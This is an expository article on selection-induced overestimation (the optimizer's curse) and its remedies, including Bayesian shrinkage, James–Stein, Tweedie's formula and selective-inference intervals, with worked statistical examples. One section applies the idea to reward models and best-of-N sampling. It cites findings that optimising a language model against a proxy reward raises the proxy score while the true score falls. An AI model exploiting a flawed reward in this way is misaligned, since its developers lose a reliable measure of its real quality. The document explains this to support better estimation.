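# Bayesian shrinkage and pessimistic estimation as remedies for selection-induced overestimation

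## Why the best-looking option disappoints

Bayesian shrinkage and pessimistic estimation are two families of methods for dealing with the same statistical error. When someone compares several options using uncertain estimates of their worth and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option turns out, on average, to be worse than estimated. Shrinkage moves an estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and pessimism lowers an estimate to account for its uncertainty. Economists know the error from auctions and medical researchers from early-stage studies. Developers of language models now face it too, because they use a learned score to choose among a model's answers and to train the model.

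The target is the quantity one wants to be high, and nobody can observe it when choosing. A firm picking an oil field to develop, for example, does not know how much profit each field would bring. It instead ranks the fields by a proxy, a measured or predicted score such as an analyst's forecast. The forecast is an unbiased estimate if its errors average out to zero, so that many independent forecasts for the same field would centre on its actual profit.

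Unbiased forecasts protect the firm from systematic disappointment only if it chooses a field before seeing them. The firm instead chooses after reading the forecasts, so it is more likely to pick a field if the forecast is too high and less likely if the forecast is too low. The forecasts for the chosen fields therefore tend to be too high, even though the forecasts as a whole are not.

Selection-induced overestimation is the amount by which the chosen option's estimate is expected to exceed its true value because the option was chosen for its high estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) use the title phrase for the case where each estimate is unbiased on its own. They wrote for decision analysts, who compute expected values for business choices, and by "true value" they meant the figure that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would produce.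 A real study might cost $50,000 where the complete one would cost millions, and its result is a noisy version of the complete one's. Smith and Winkler measure the overestimation by the "postdecision surprise", the value an option finally delivers minus its estimated value. The surprise is negative on average for a decision maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate.

### The proof

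Write V(i) for the estimate of option i and μ(i) for its true value. Let c be the chosen option, the one with the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first inequality holds because b is truly best, so μ(b) is at least μ(c). The second holds because c has the highest estimate, so V(c) is at least V(b). The choice of b depends only on the true values, so V(b) is an unbiased estimate of μ(b), and the right-hand side averages to zero over the possible errors. The left-hand side therefore averages to at least zero, so the expected maximum of the estimates is at least the expected true value of the option chosen.

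*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out this short argument, which requires few assumptions. The errors need not be normally distributed, independent, or equally large for every option. The excess is positive unless the truly best option always has the top estimate, in which case it is zero.

People with statistical training can still find the result odd. One reader of *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, was confused for a long time because the result seemed to break a basic rule about averaging averages. The reader eventually saw that the choice is itself a random variable. V(b) refers to the same option regardless of the errors, while V(c) refers to whichever option has the highest estimate, which depends on the errors.

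### How large the overestimate is

The proof establishes the direction of the bias but not its size. Calculating the size requires assumptions, and the standard ones are that all options have the same true value and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The highest of n estimates lies below a value v only if all n do. If each has probability F(v) of lying below v, the highest has probability F(v)^n, which shrinks as n grows, so the distribution of the winner's estimate moves upwards with every option added.

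Smith and Winkler give the expected overestimate, in standard deviations of the error, as 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. It is about 2 for thirty options, according to a passage from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) offers the formula (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ for n options, which is accurate from two options to a hundred million. It gives 3.24 for a thousand options and 4.87 for a million.

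Suppose a pension fund compares a thousand investment managers, all of whom will actually return 5% a year, using forecasts with a standard error of two percentage points. The best-looking manager will have a forecast of about 11.5%. Adding another thousand managers would barely raise that forecast, because the overestimate grows very slowly with the number of options. But it grows in direct proportion to the standard error, so forecasts twice as noisy would put the winner at about 18%.

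Equal true values are the worst case, because then even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with a standard error of one, and found that the overestimate shrinks as the separation Δ grows. Their published figures for this case were wrong. A consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out the mistake, which lay in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, supplied new numbers. These are some of them:

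| Separation Δ | Overestimate as printed in 2006 | Corrected overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction leaves the direction of the effect unchanged but changes the practical message a good deal. A gap of one standard error between neighbouring options removes little more than a third of the overestimation, rather than the three quarters or so in the old figures. Even at a gap of two standard errors, where the decision maker picks the right option more than nine times in ten, the estimate is still too high by a fifth of a standard error. This is because the best option loses mostly when its own estimate comes out low, so its estimates in the cases where it wins are too high on average. Ben-Haim still reprints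 the uncorrected table in notes dated twelve years after the correction.

Shared errors reduce this overestimation. If all the forecasts for developing an oil field rest on the same guess about how much oil it holds, a wrong guess raises or lowers every forecast together and gives no plan an advantage. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, by the same fixed amount. When the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's estimate exceeds the truth by half that amount on average. When the errors always agree, the average excess is zero. By the same arithmetic, when the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high and the winner's estimate exceeds the truth by the full amount.

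Many small choices can inflate an estimate as much as one large choice. Gelman describes work with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, independent of Smith and Winkler's and published a year later, on decision trees. In these trees, a person first lands in one of many situations and then picks between two options, and the value of the whole tree is an average over the situations. Averaging reduces the random scatter in the estimates but keeps the upward bias that each choice adds. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the estimate for the whole tree is too high by 0.56 standard errors of a single estimate, however many situations there are.

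Gelman also points out that the decisions themselves may be good, which the word "curse" tends to obscure. The pension fund loses nothing by hiring the manager with the 11.5% forecast, since all thousand are equally good, but its budget will fall short if it plans to spend the 11.5%. The winner's curse in auctions has a similar mathematical structure but a more direct cost. When builders bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost of the job and must then do the work at that price.

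Researchers are as prone to this mistake as executives. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decision-making published in *Management Science* over the past decade. All but two evaluated a decision policy using outcomes predicted by a model fitted to data, a method that can produce this kind of overestimate. Bastani and colleagues show that the method can produce large, spurious benefits even when all the usual justifications for it hold.

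### Reward models and best-of-N

With language models, the proxy is usually a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to predict how good a response is. Lambert (2025) describes the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People read pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train the reward model to give each response a score r, so that the predicted probability of a person preferring response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means about an 88% chance of being preferred. The developers then train the language model with a learning algorithm that makes responses with high reward-model scores more likely. Best-of-N uses the same scores without changing the language model. It draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest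 score. According to Lambert, "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on an answer, often use related techniques. Lambert adds that training on human preferences is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers.

Best-of-N has the same form as the pension fund's problem, with N responses in place of the managers. If a thousand responses were equally good and the reward model's errors were independent and normal, the winning score would be too high by an average of 3.2 standard deviations of the error. A real reward model's errors may not fit these assumptions, and a proxy can also fail under selection in other ways.

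### Four ways a proxy fails

The general observation is old. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argued that the law covers at least four different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, worked them out more formally. With "divergence" in place of their "Goodhart", the four are these:

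- Regressional divergence: proxy and target differ by noise, and selection favours options with positive noise. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player in the world, who when Garrabrant wrote stood 6′3″.
- Extremal divergence: selection reaches proxy values at which the relation seen in ordinary data no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
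- Causal divergence: someone raises the proxy by an action that leaves the target where it was, though the two were correlated before. A teacher who alters the marks in the register has better marks and no better pupils.
- Adversarial divergence: another party with different aims knows the proxy and exploits it. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

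Several of these can operate at once, and an experiment with reward models suggests that they do. To avoid the expense of human judges, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large "gold" reward model in their place. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised a language model's output against the small ones by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N with N as high as 60,000. Reward models are trained only on differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. To make the models comparable, Gao and colleagues set the average score of the original language model's responses to zero. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

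Gao and colleagues show that if the true scores are normal and the error is independent noise, either normal or confined to a narrow range, the expected gold score lags behind the proxy score but always rises with it. So the fall in the gold score came from either another kind of noise or another mechanism, and they expect extremal divergence to be mainly responsible.

The optimizer's curse is a case of regressional divergence, which Garrabrant lists it under alongside regression to the mean and the winner's curse. He considers this the most benign of the four types of divergence and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever proxy and target differ at all. It is benign because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, even though that value is an overestimate.

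That last claim holds only if the noise is about equally large for every option, a condition Garrabrant doesn't state. A reader's comment under Muehlhauser's post gives an example where the noise is unequal. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has a label giving the number of coins plus a random error. For one box the error is always zero, and its label reads 50. For the other nine the error is the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and their labels run from 36 to 60. All nine hold 45 coins. Anyone who goes by the highest label opens the box marked 60 and finds 45 coins, missing the one box that was certain to hold 50.

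## Correcting estimates with a prior

A pension fund that takes an 11.5% forecast at face value ignores its own knowledge that very few investment managers return that much. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with such background knowledge before choosing, a practice they call "disciplined skepticism". Before seeing the estimates, the decision maker expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the true values. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the estimates to give a posterior distribution, which describes how likely each possible true value is given the estimates. The posterior mean then replaces the raw estimate, both for ranking the options and for forecasting what the chosen one will deliver.

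### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and each estimate V is the true value μ plus normal noise with mean zero and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of μ is proportional to its prior density times the density of V given μ:

p(μ | V) ∝ exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²).

The combined exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also a normal distribution and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives

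posterior mean = m + s(V − m), where s = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The shrinkage factor s is the fraction of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that remains after the correction. Estimates differ partly because the options really differ (variance τ²) and partly because of noise (variance σ²), and s is the share of the total variance due to real differences. The remaining uncertainty about μ has variance sσ², which is smaller than both τ² and σ².

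If managers' true returns average 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and forecasts have a standard error of two points, then s = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The forecast of 11.5% shrinks to 5 + 0.2 × 6.5 = 6.3%. If every manager truly returns 5%, then τ² and s are both zero, and every manager's corrected forecast is 5%.

Better data reduce the shrinkage. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, give the formula for repeated measurements, in which averaging n independent measurements divides the noise variance by n. Four independent forecasts of each manager's return would raise s from 0.2 to 0.5, and sixteen would raise it to 0.8.

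Technology companies apply the formula to randomised tests of product changes. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Meta. Each experiment has its own noise variance and therefore its own shrinkage factor. The prior mean is zero, so every measured effect shrinks towards zero.

### The zero-disappointment theorem

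Smith and Winkler proved that posterior means remove the optimizer's curse. Let V now be the full set of estimates, M(i) the posterior mean of μ(i) given V, and c the chosen option. If the prior and the error model are right, and the choice depends only on V, then the expected disappointment E[M(c) − μ(c)] is zero.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, sets out the proof in a few lines. Hold the estimates V fixed. The choice c is then fixed as well, and so is M(c). The average true value of option c, given those estimates, is M(c) by the definition of a posterior mean. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for each possible set of estimates, and so it is zero on average over all of them:

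E[M(c) − μ(c)] = E[ E[M(c) − μ(c) | V] ] = E[M(c) − M(c)] = 0.

This works for any rule that picks c from the estimates. The fund may hire the manager with the highest posterior mean, the highest raw forecast or the third-highest forecast, and in each case the posterior mean for that manager will be right on average. The theorem covers choosing the highest posterior mean because that is itself a rule based on V. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates with the same problem, which is a fair complaint about many adjustments but not about this one.

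An unbiased forecast is right on average over all the forecasts an analyst might have produced for a given true return, while a posterior mean is right on average over all the true returns that might lie behind the given forecasts. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning": a decision maker knows the estimates but not the true values, so the average should be taken over the true values with the estimates held fixed.

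However, the posterior mean is biased for any manager whose true return differs from the prior mean. If a manager's true return is 7%, the shrunk forecasts will average only 5.4%.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- The prior is right, meaning that true values occur with the frequencies the prior gives them.
- The error model is right. It must correctly describe how the estimates scatter around the true values, including the size of the errors, any systematic bias and any correlation between options, and it must do so for extreme estimates as well as ordinary ones.
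- The posterior takes account of everything that influenced the choice. If the fund also acts on a rumour about a manager, or computes the posterior from the winner's forecast while ignoring relevant information in the others, the guarantee lapses.
- Choosing an option does not change its true value or the way its estimate relates to that value.

The theorem does not require normal distributions, which only simplify the formula. It also allows correlated errors and unequal noise. The estimates can even be biased, since an error model can include a known bias.

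The guarantee also holds only on average over the prior. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 4, and ten options all have a true value of exactly 0. The highest estimate will average about 3.1 and shrink to about 0.6, which is still too high. Averaged over the prior, this error is cancelled by other sets of true values for which the posterior mean is too low.

### Dawid's selection paradox

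The overestimate in a raw winning score grows with the number of options, yet the shrinkage formula has no term for that number. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to the general puzzle behind this. He described the Bayesian view that the posterior for an option is the same whether someone named the option in advance or picked it because of its estimate. The posterior already accounts for all the data, and the data determine the choice, so the choice adds no information. Frequentist statisticians, who judge a method by its performance over repeated samples with the true values held fixed, do correct for selection. *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection* (Harville, 2022) describes the Bayesian position as conventional wisdom that people generally regard as counterintuitive and even paradoxical.

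Senn (2008) checked the claim with a simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*. In each of 1,000 runs, Senn drew ten true values from a prior with variance 1 and added noise with variance 4 to produce the estimates. Senn then kept one option at random in half the runs and the option with the highest estimate in the other half. The formula predicts that true values should rise by 0.2 for each unit of the estimate, and the fitted slopes were 0.19 for the random options and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher estimates, but a given estimate implied about the same expected true value in both groups.

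The correction still grows with the number of options, because the top estimate is higher on average when there are more of them, and the formula subtracts a fixed fraction of that estimate's distance from the prior mean. With Senn's variances and a prior mean of zero, the best of ten estimates averages 3.4 and the formula subtracts 2.8, while the best of a thousand averages 7.2 and the formula subtracts 5.8.

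#### Priors that claim too little or too much

As the prior variance τ² grows, s approaches 1 and the posterior mean approaches the raw estimate. The winner's raw estimate is still too high on average, but only slightly, because using a wide prior means assuming that the options' true values lie far apart. With ten options and a noise variance of 4, the average overestimate for the winner is 3.1 when the true values are all equal, but only 0.6 when they have a variance of 100.

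However, people often choose a wide prior because they know little, not because they believe the options are far apart. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) tested the effect of such a prior in a simulation with 100,000 true values, most of them close to zero, and noise with a standard deviation of one. Yekutieli selected the 932 cases whose estimates were more than 3.1 away from zero and computed intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. With the correct prior, the intervals contained 95.3% of the selected true values. With a completely flat prior, they contained 95.1% of all 100,000 true values but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

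Dawid made the same point in a comment on Senn's *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), where he wrote that the sensitivity of the result to the prior can be "enormously inflated" when people select by optimising.

Even a correct prior leaves some frequentists dissatisfied. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, take a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, noise with variance 0.2, and a rule that keeps only positive estimates. A true value of −0.5 passes this filter 13% of the time. In those cases, an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time does so only about 57% of the time. A strict Bayesian would reply that the intervals are still right 90% of the time on average over all the cases that pass, but Rasines and Young think most Bayesians would find the behaviour too extreme. The average seems the right measure for a fund that makes many similar decisions, but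 it is less reassuring to someone with a reason to worry about one particular option.

Senn argues that the paradox arises because an ordinary normal prior contains far more information than people realise. Stating its mean, variance and shape amounts to having already measured thousands of drug treatments with enormous samples. The results for the other nine treatments in an experiment add nothing to that, so they drop out of the formula.

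The other candidates' estimates affect the posterior mean of the best one when the prior mean is itself uncertain. Senn considers chemically similar drugs that share an unknown class average. Suppose the noise variance is half the prior variance, the best drug has an estimate of 3, and the others average 1. With independent priors centred on zero, the posterior mean for the best drug is 2, however many drugs there are. If all the drugs in the class are equally effective and there are a hundred of them, the posterior mean falls to about 1.

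In a situation like this, applying the simple formula to the winner's estimate alone gives the wrong answer. Lu and Deng calculated the size of the mistake for ten options with a noise variance of 4 and a prior variance of 1, half of which comes from a shared class average. The simple formula shrinks a winning estimate of 3.25 to 0.65, but the true value behind such an estimate averages only 0.40. When the errors have more in common than the true values do, the formula shrinks the estimate too much. Computing the posterior from all ten estimates avoids both mistakes and requires no further adjustment for selection.

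#### When a Bayesian does have to adjust

Dawid's argument assumes that the posterior uses all the relevant data, an assumption that fails when someone has hidden some of the data. Senn gives the example of a researcher who takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of twenty and reports only the highest group average. A Bayesian who reads the report has to allow for the selection, because the nine missing averages estimate the same true value as the one reported.

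Yekutieli illustrates the difference with students whose true ability has mean 0 and variance 1, and whose exam scores equal that ability plus noise with variance 1. If a college admits everyone who scores above zero, a professor there who sees a score of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5, which is the value the shrinkage formula gives. Now suppose every student takes the exam until they pass by scoring above zero, and the school keeps only the passing score. The best prediction from a score of 1 is then only 0.10. This comes from dividing the usual posterior density at each level of ability by the probability that a student of that ability passes on a single attempt, then rescaling the result. The division gives more weight to weak students, who needed more attempts.

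Mudd and colleagues make the same distinction for product tests. A company needs no extra correction if it tests many different changes and launches the best ones, but it does if it tests one change repeatedly and estimates the effect only from the tests that met the launch criteria.

Rasines and Young generally recommend the adjusted posterior because it is often unclear which situation one is in. But when the options are distinct and all the estimates are available, the adjustment can make predictions too low. The professor who followed this advice would predict 0.10 for students whose ability averages 0.5.

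### A better forecast and a better choice

Shrinkage can improve both the forecast for the chosen option and the choice itself, but it often improves only the forecast. When all options share one prior and one noise variance, they also share one shrinkage factor, so the option with the highest estimate still has the highest posterior mean. The pension fund hires the same manager but budgets for 6.3% instead of 11.5%. Likewise, if all responses share one prior and the reward model's error variance is the same for each, best-of-N returns the same response with or without shrinkage.

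The ranking can change when the noise differs between options. Take two options whose true values share a prior with mean 0 and variance 1:

| Option | Estimate | Noise variance | Shrinkage factor | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 4 | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1.2 |

Option A's estimate is twice option B's, but its posterior mean is only half as large. A would need an estimate of 6.0 to equal B's posterior mean. B could still be the worse choice, since the two posteriors overlap a good deal, but if the errors are independent, B has about a 73% chance of being truly better.

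Different priors can also change the ranking, even with equal noise. Suppose the prior and noise variances are both 1. A drug from a class that usually does nothing (prior mean 0) has an estimate of 2.0, which shrinks to 1.0. A drug from a class with a good record (prior mean 1) has an estimate of 1.6, which shrinks only to 1.3.

Shrinkage also matters when one alternative has a known value, because a known value does not shrink. If launching a product costs 1.0 and the estimated benefit is 3.0 with a shrinkage factor of 0.2, the expected benefit is only 0.6, so the company should not launch it. This effect does not show up when comparing products with equally noisy estimates, because shrinkage does not change their ranking.

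Whenever the rankings do differ, the posterior means give the better choice on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* includes a short proof of this, a question that its author says Smith and Winkler did not explicitly address. Let k be the option with the highest posterior mean and j the option that some other rule picks from the same estimates. By the argument used for the theorem, the expected true values of k and j equal the expected values of M(k) and M(j). Since M(k) is at least as large as M(j) for every set of estimates,

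E[μ(k)] − E[μ(j)] = E[M(k) − M(j)] ≥ 0.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also describes a remedy that corrects only the forecast. If each option has two independent, unbiased estimates, the decision maker can choose by one and use the other to predict the chosen option's value. The errors in the second estimate did not influence the choice, so the prediction is unbiased. The method needs no prior, but the choice uses only part of the data and still favours options with noisy estimates.

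The improvement in the choice depends on the prior being right, as the boxes of gold coins from the previous section show. One box had an exact label of 50, and the highest of the nine unreliable labels was 60. The dice errors on those nine labels have a variance of 66.5. Someone who expects boxes to hold 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, would shrink the 60 to about 49 (treating the errors as normally distributed) and correctly open the box marked 50. With a standard deviation of 10, they would shrink it only to 54 and open the wrong box. Ben-Haim accepts Smith and Winkler's theorem but objects to the remedy because it requires probability distributions that someone must first obtain.

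## Estimating the prior from data

Ben-Haim's objection is much weaker when there are estimates for many similar options. The average of those estimates is a reasonable guess at the prior mean m. Their variance is a guess at τ² + σ², so if the noise variance σ² is known, subtracting it gives a guess at τ². Statisticians call the use of such a prior empirical Bayes.

### The James–Stein estimator

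The shrinkage factor s equals 1 − σ²/(τ² + σ²), so the total variance of the estimates is all that remains to be found if the noise variance is known. Take N options with the same noise variance and an average estimate of V̄, and let S be the sum of the squared distances of the estimates from V̄. If true values and noise are both normal, (N − 3)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(τ² + σ²). Substituting it gives

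shrunken estimate = V̄ + ŝ(V − V̄), where ŝ = 1 − (N − 3)σ²/S.

Willard James and Charles Stein published the original form of this estimator in 1961. In practice, analysts replace a negative ŝ with zero.

The best-known illustration uses baseball. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris took 18 players who, according to the description of the data at Swarthmore College, had each batted exactly 45 times by a certain date in the 1970 season. The task is to predict each player's batting average, the share of at-bats that produce a hit, for the rest of the season. Together the players had 215 hits in 810 at-bats, so V̄ = 0.265. If each at-bat is like a coin toss with that chance of success, the noise variance is 0.265 × 0.735/45 = 0.00433. The squared distances add up to S = 0.0824, so

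ŝ = 1 − 15 × 0.00433/0.0824 = 0.212.

Nearly four fifths of the variation between players was therefore luck. Roberto Clemente's early average of 0.400 shrinks to 0.265 + 0.212 × 0.135 = 0.294. The table gives the four best starters and the two worst.

| Player | Hits in first 45 at-bats | Early average | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 18 | 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.346 |
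| Robinson | 17 | 0.378 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
| Howard | 16 | 0.356 | 0.285 | 0.276 |
| Johnstone | 15 | 0.333 | 0.280 | 0.222 |
| Munson | 8 | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 7 | 0.156 | 0.242 | 0.200 |

The four players who started best averaged 0.367 early on and 0.286 afterwards. Their shrunken estimates average 0.287. Over all 18 players, shrinkage cuts the sum of squared errors from 0.075 to 0.021.

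James and Stein proved that, with normal noise and at least four options, the shrunken estimates have a lower total expected squared error than the raw ones for every possible set of true values, even sets that no common distribution produced. But the guarantee covers only the total, so an individual estimate can be worse. A player whose true average is 0.346 would get a shrunken estimate of only about 0.282 on average. Efron and Morris chose the group to include Clemente because they presumed he was an outlier. He had already won four batting titles, so anyone who knew his record had a reason not to use the other 17 players as his prior.

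The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the winner's estimate will be accurate. In the previous section's example of ten options with the same true value, a fixed prior left the winner's estimate 0.6 too high on average. The James–Stein estimator leaves it 0.8 too high, because ten estimates are too few to show reliably that the options are equal. With a hundred options, the average overestimate is 1.0 with the fixed prior and 0.3 with the James–Stein estimator.

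A hierarchical model deals more carefully with this uncertainty. It gives the unknown quantities η = (m, τ²) a prior of their own and averages over the values that the data leave plausible:

p(μ | all estimates) = ∫ p(μ | V, η) p(η | all estimates) dη.

Empirical Bayes instead uses a single estimate of η and treats it as certain. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, argue that this makes the resulting intervals too narrow, and that they can be much too narrow when there are few groups. They follow I. J. Good in treating empirical Bayes as an approximation to the full hierarchical model, one that works well when there are many groups. Since the full model is now easy to compute, they see few reasons left to use the approximation.

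### Tweedie's formula

The James–Stein estimator shrinks every estimate by the same fraction, which is right only if the true values are roughly normal. Suppose that 90% of drugs have no effect, the other 10% have effects with mean 0 and variance 9, and the noise variance is 1. The variance of effects across all drugs is then 0.9, so a normal prior gives s = 0.47. That prior shrinks an estimate of 5 to 2.4, but the correct posterior mean is 4.5, because such an estimate almost certainly comes from a drug that works. It shrinks an estimate of 2 to 0.9, but the correct value is 0.3, because most such estimates come from drugs with no effect.

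Tweedie's formula avoids having to choose a shape for the prior. Let g be the density of the true values and f the density of the estimates, so that f(V) = ∫ g(μ)φ(V − μ)dμ, where φ is the normal density of the noise. Differentiating φ(V − μ) with respect to V multiplies it by (μ − V)/σ². Hence f′(V) = f(V)(E[μ | V] − V)/σ², and rearranging gives

E[μ | V] = V + σ² × d/dV log f(V).

The formula no longer contains the unknown g, only the noise variance and the distribution f of the estimates, which anyone with enough estimates can plot. Where f falls steeply, many more options have estimates just below V than just above it, so luck probably helped raise an option's estimate to V, and the correction is large. If f is normal, the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage.

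In *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Efron proposed the formula as a remedy for selection bias. He named it after Maurice Tweedie, whom Herbert Robbins had credited in 1956, although *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling* (2025) cites a finding that Dyson had the formula in 1926. Geneticists use it to correct the largest effects in genome-wide studies. According to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, they divide the range of the estimates into intervals of equal width, count the estimates in each, fit a smooth curve to the counts and take the slope of the curve's logarithm. Efron's *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014) applies the method to gene activity in 52 prostate cancer patients and 50 healthy men. The formula lowered the score of the gene with the largest difference from 5.29 to 4.09,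 in units of the noise's standard deviation.

The slope of the fitted curve is least reliable at the extremes, where there are fewest estimates and where the winner lies. Polson and colleagues add that a smoothed curve may not match any prior, in which case the result isn't a posterior mean under any model. With normal noise, a posterior mean always rises with the estimate, but a value computed from a badly fitted curve can fall and so reverse the ranking of two options. They recommend fitting a prior and deriving the curve from it. The usual versions of the method also assume independent estimates, a limitation that *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) aims to remove.

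### Corrections that need no prior

Frequentists can correct the winner's estimate without assuming anything about how the true values are distributed. The method in *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) requires only that the estimates be approximately normal with known variances. It offers two guarantees, both of which hold whatever the true values are. An interval with unconditional coverage contains the winner's true value at least 95% of the time, averaged over whichever option wins. Conditional coverage is stricter and requires at least 95% coverage among the cases in which any given option wins.

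The conditional method accounts for the winner's estimate having to exceed the runner-up's by modeling it as a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's estimate. The corrected value is the true mean μ for which the observed estimate would be the median of that truncated distribution. This makes the corrected value equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose the standard error is 1, the winner's estimate is 3, and there is only one rival. If the rival's estimate is 0, the corrected value is still 3.0. If the rival's estimate is 2.9, the corrected value is −3.8, below both raw estimates, and the interval around it is very wide.

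Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It begins with a simultaneous interval, wide enough to cover all the options at once with 99.5% probability, and applies the conditional method only to values inside it. In the example, this keeps the corrected value from falling below about zero. However, the hybrid method guarantees only unconditional coverage.

Their main application concerns neighbourhoods in the 50 largest commuting zones in the United States. In each zone they selected the top third of census tracts by estimated economic mobility, measured by the adult income rank of children from poorer families. The raw estimates put these tracts 12.25 percentile points above the tracts where families with housing vouchers lived. The hybrid method lowered this to 10.27 and the conditional method to 8.19. Both methods also widened the intervals, from an average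 of 1.1 points for conventional intervals to 3.3 to 3.6 for hybrid and 19 to 21 for conditional ones (the paper gives two sets of figures).

In simulations based on the same data, empirical Bayes with a normal prior typically had the smallest median error of the methods compared. But its 95% intervals were unreliable, containing the true value from less than 1% to more than 80% of the time, depending on the zone. Coverage was worse where the true values were less normally distributed.

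The correction is sometimes negligible. JOBSTART, an American trial of training for high-school dropouts, found little effect on earnings at 12 of its 13 sites but a gain of more than $6,500 over two years in San Jose. When the government tried the San Jose programme at 12 other sites, it measured a loss of $1,135. San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites in the original trial that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by no more than $3, although in simulations modelled on the trial the winning site's estimate was typically almost $2,000 too high. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two studies reflects a real difference in the programme's effect rather than the winner's curse.

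### Evidence from product experiments

Technology companies run enough randomised experiments to estimate a prior, and they can repeat some to check the corrected estimates. Mudd and colleagues did this at Meta with 167 experiments, each paired with a replication. They compared the raw estimates with two kinds of shrinkage. Global shrinkage uses one normal prior for all experiments. Hybrid shrinkage (unrelated to the hybrid intervals above) multiplies the prior variance by a local factor λ for each experiment, and λ has its own distribution. An unusually large effect makes a large λ more plausible, which reduces the shrinkage for that experiment.

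| Method | Mean absolute error (× 1,000) | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.280 | 92% |
| Global shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

Global shrinkage reduced the error by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the replications, so the improvement relative to the true effects is probably larger. If selection had badly distorted these experiments, we would expect the raw intervals to have coverage below the nominal level, but they did not. The result is therefore better evidence that shrinkage improves forecasts in general than that it removes a large winner's curse.

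Mudd and colleagues also simulated three faulty priors: one with the wrong mean, one whose tails were too thin, and one that ignored selection on a second, correlated outcome. Global shrinkage did best when its prior was right. Hybrid shrinkage was less sensitive to the faults and beat the raw estimates in every setting they tried.

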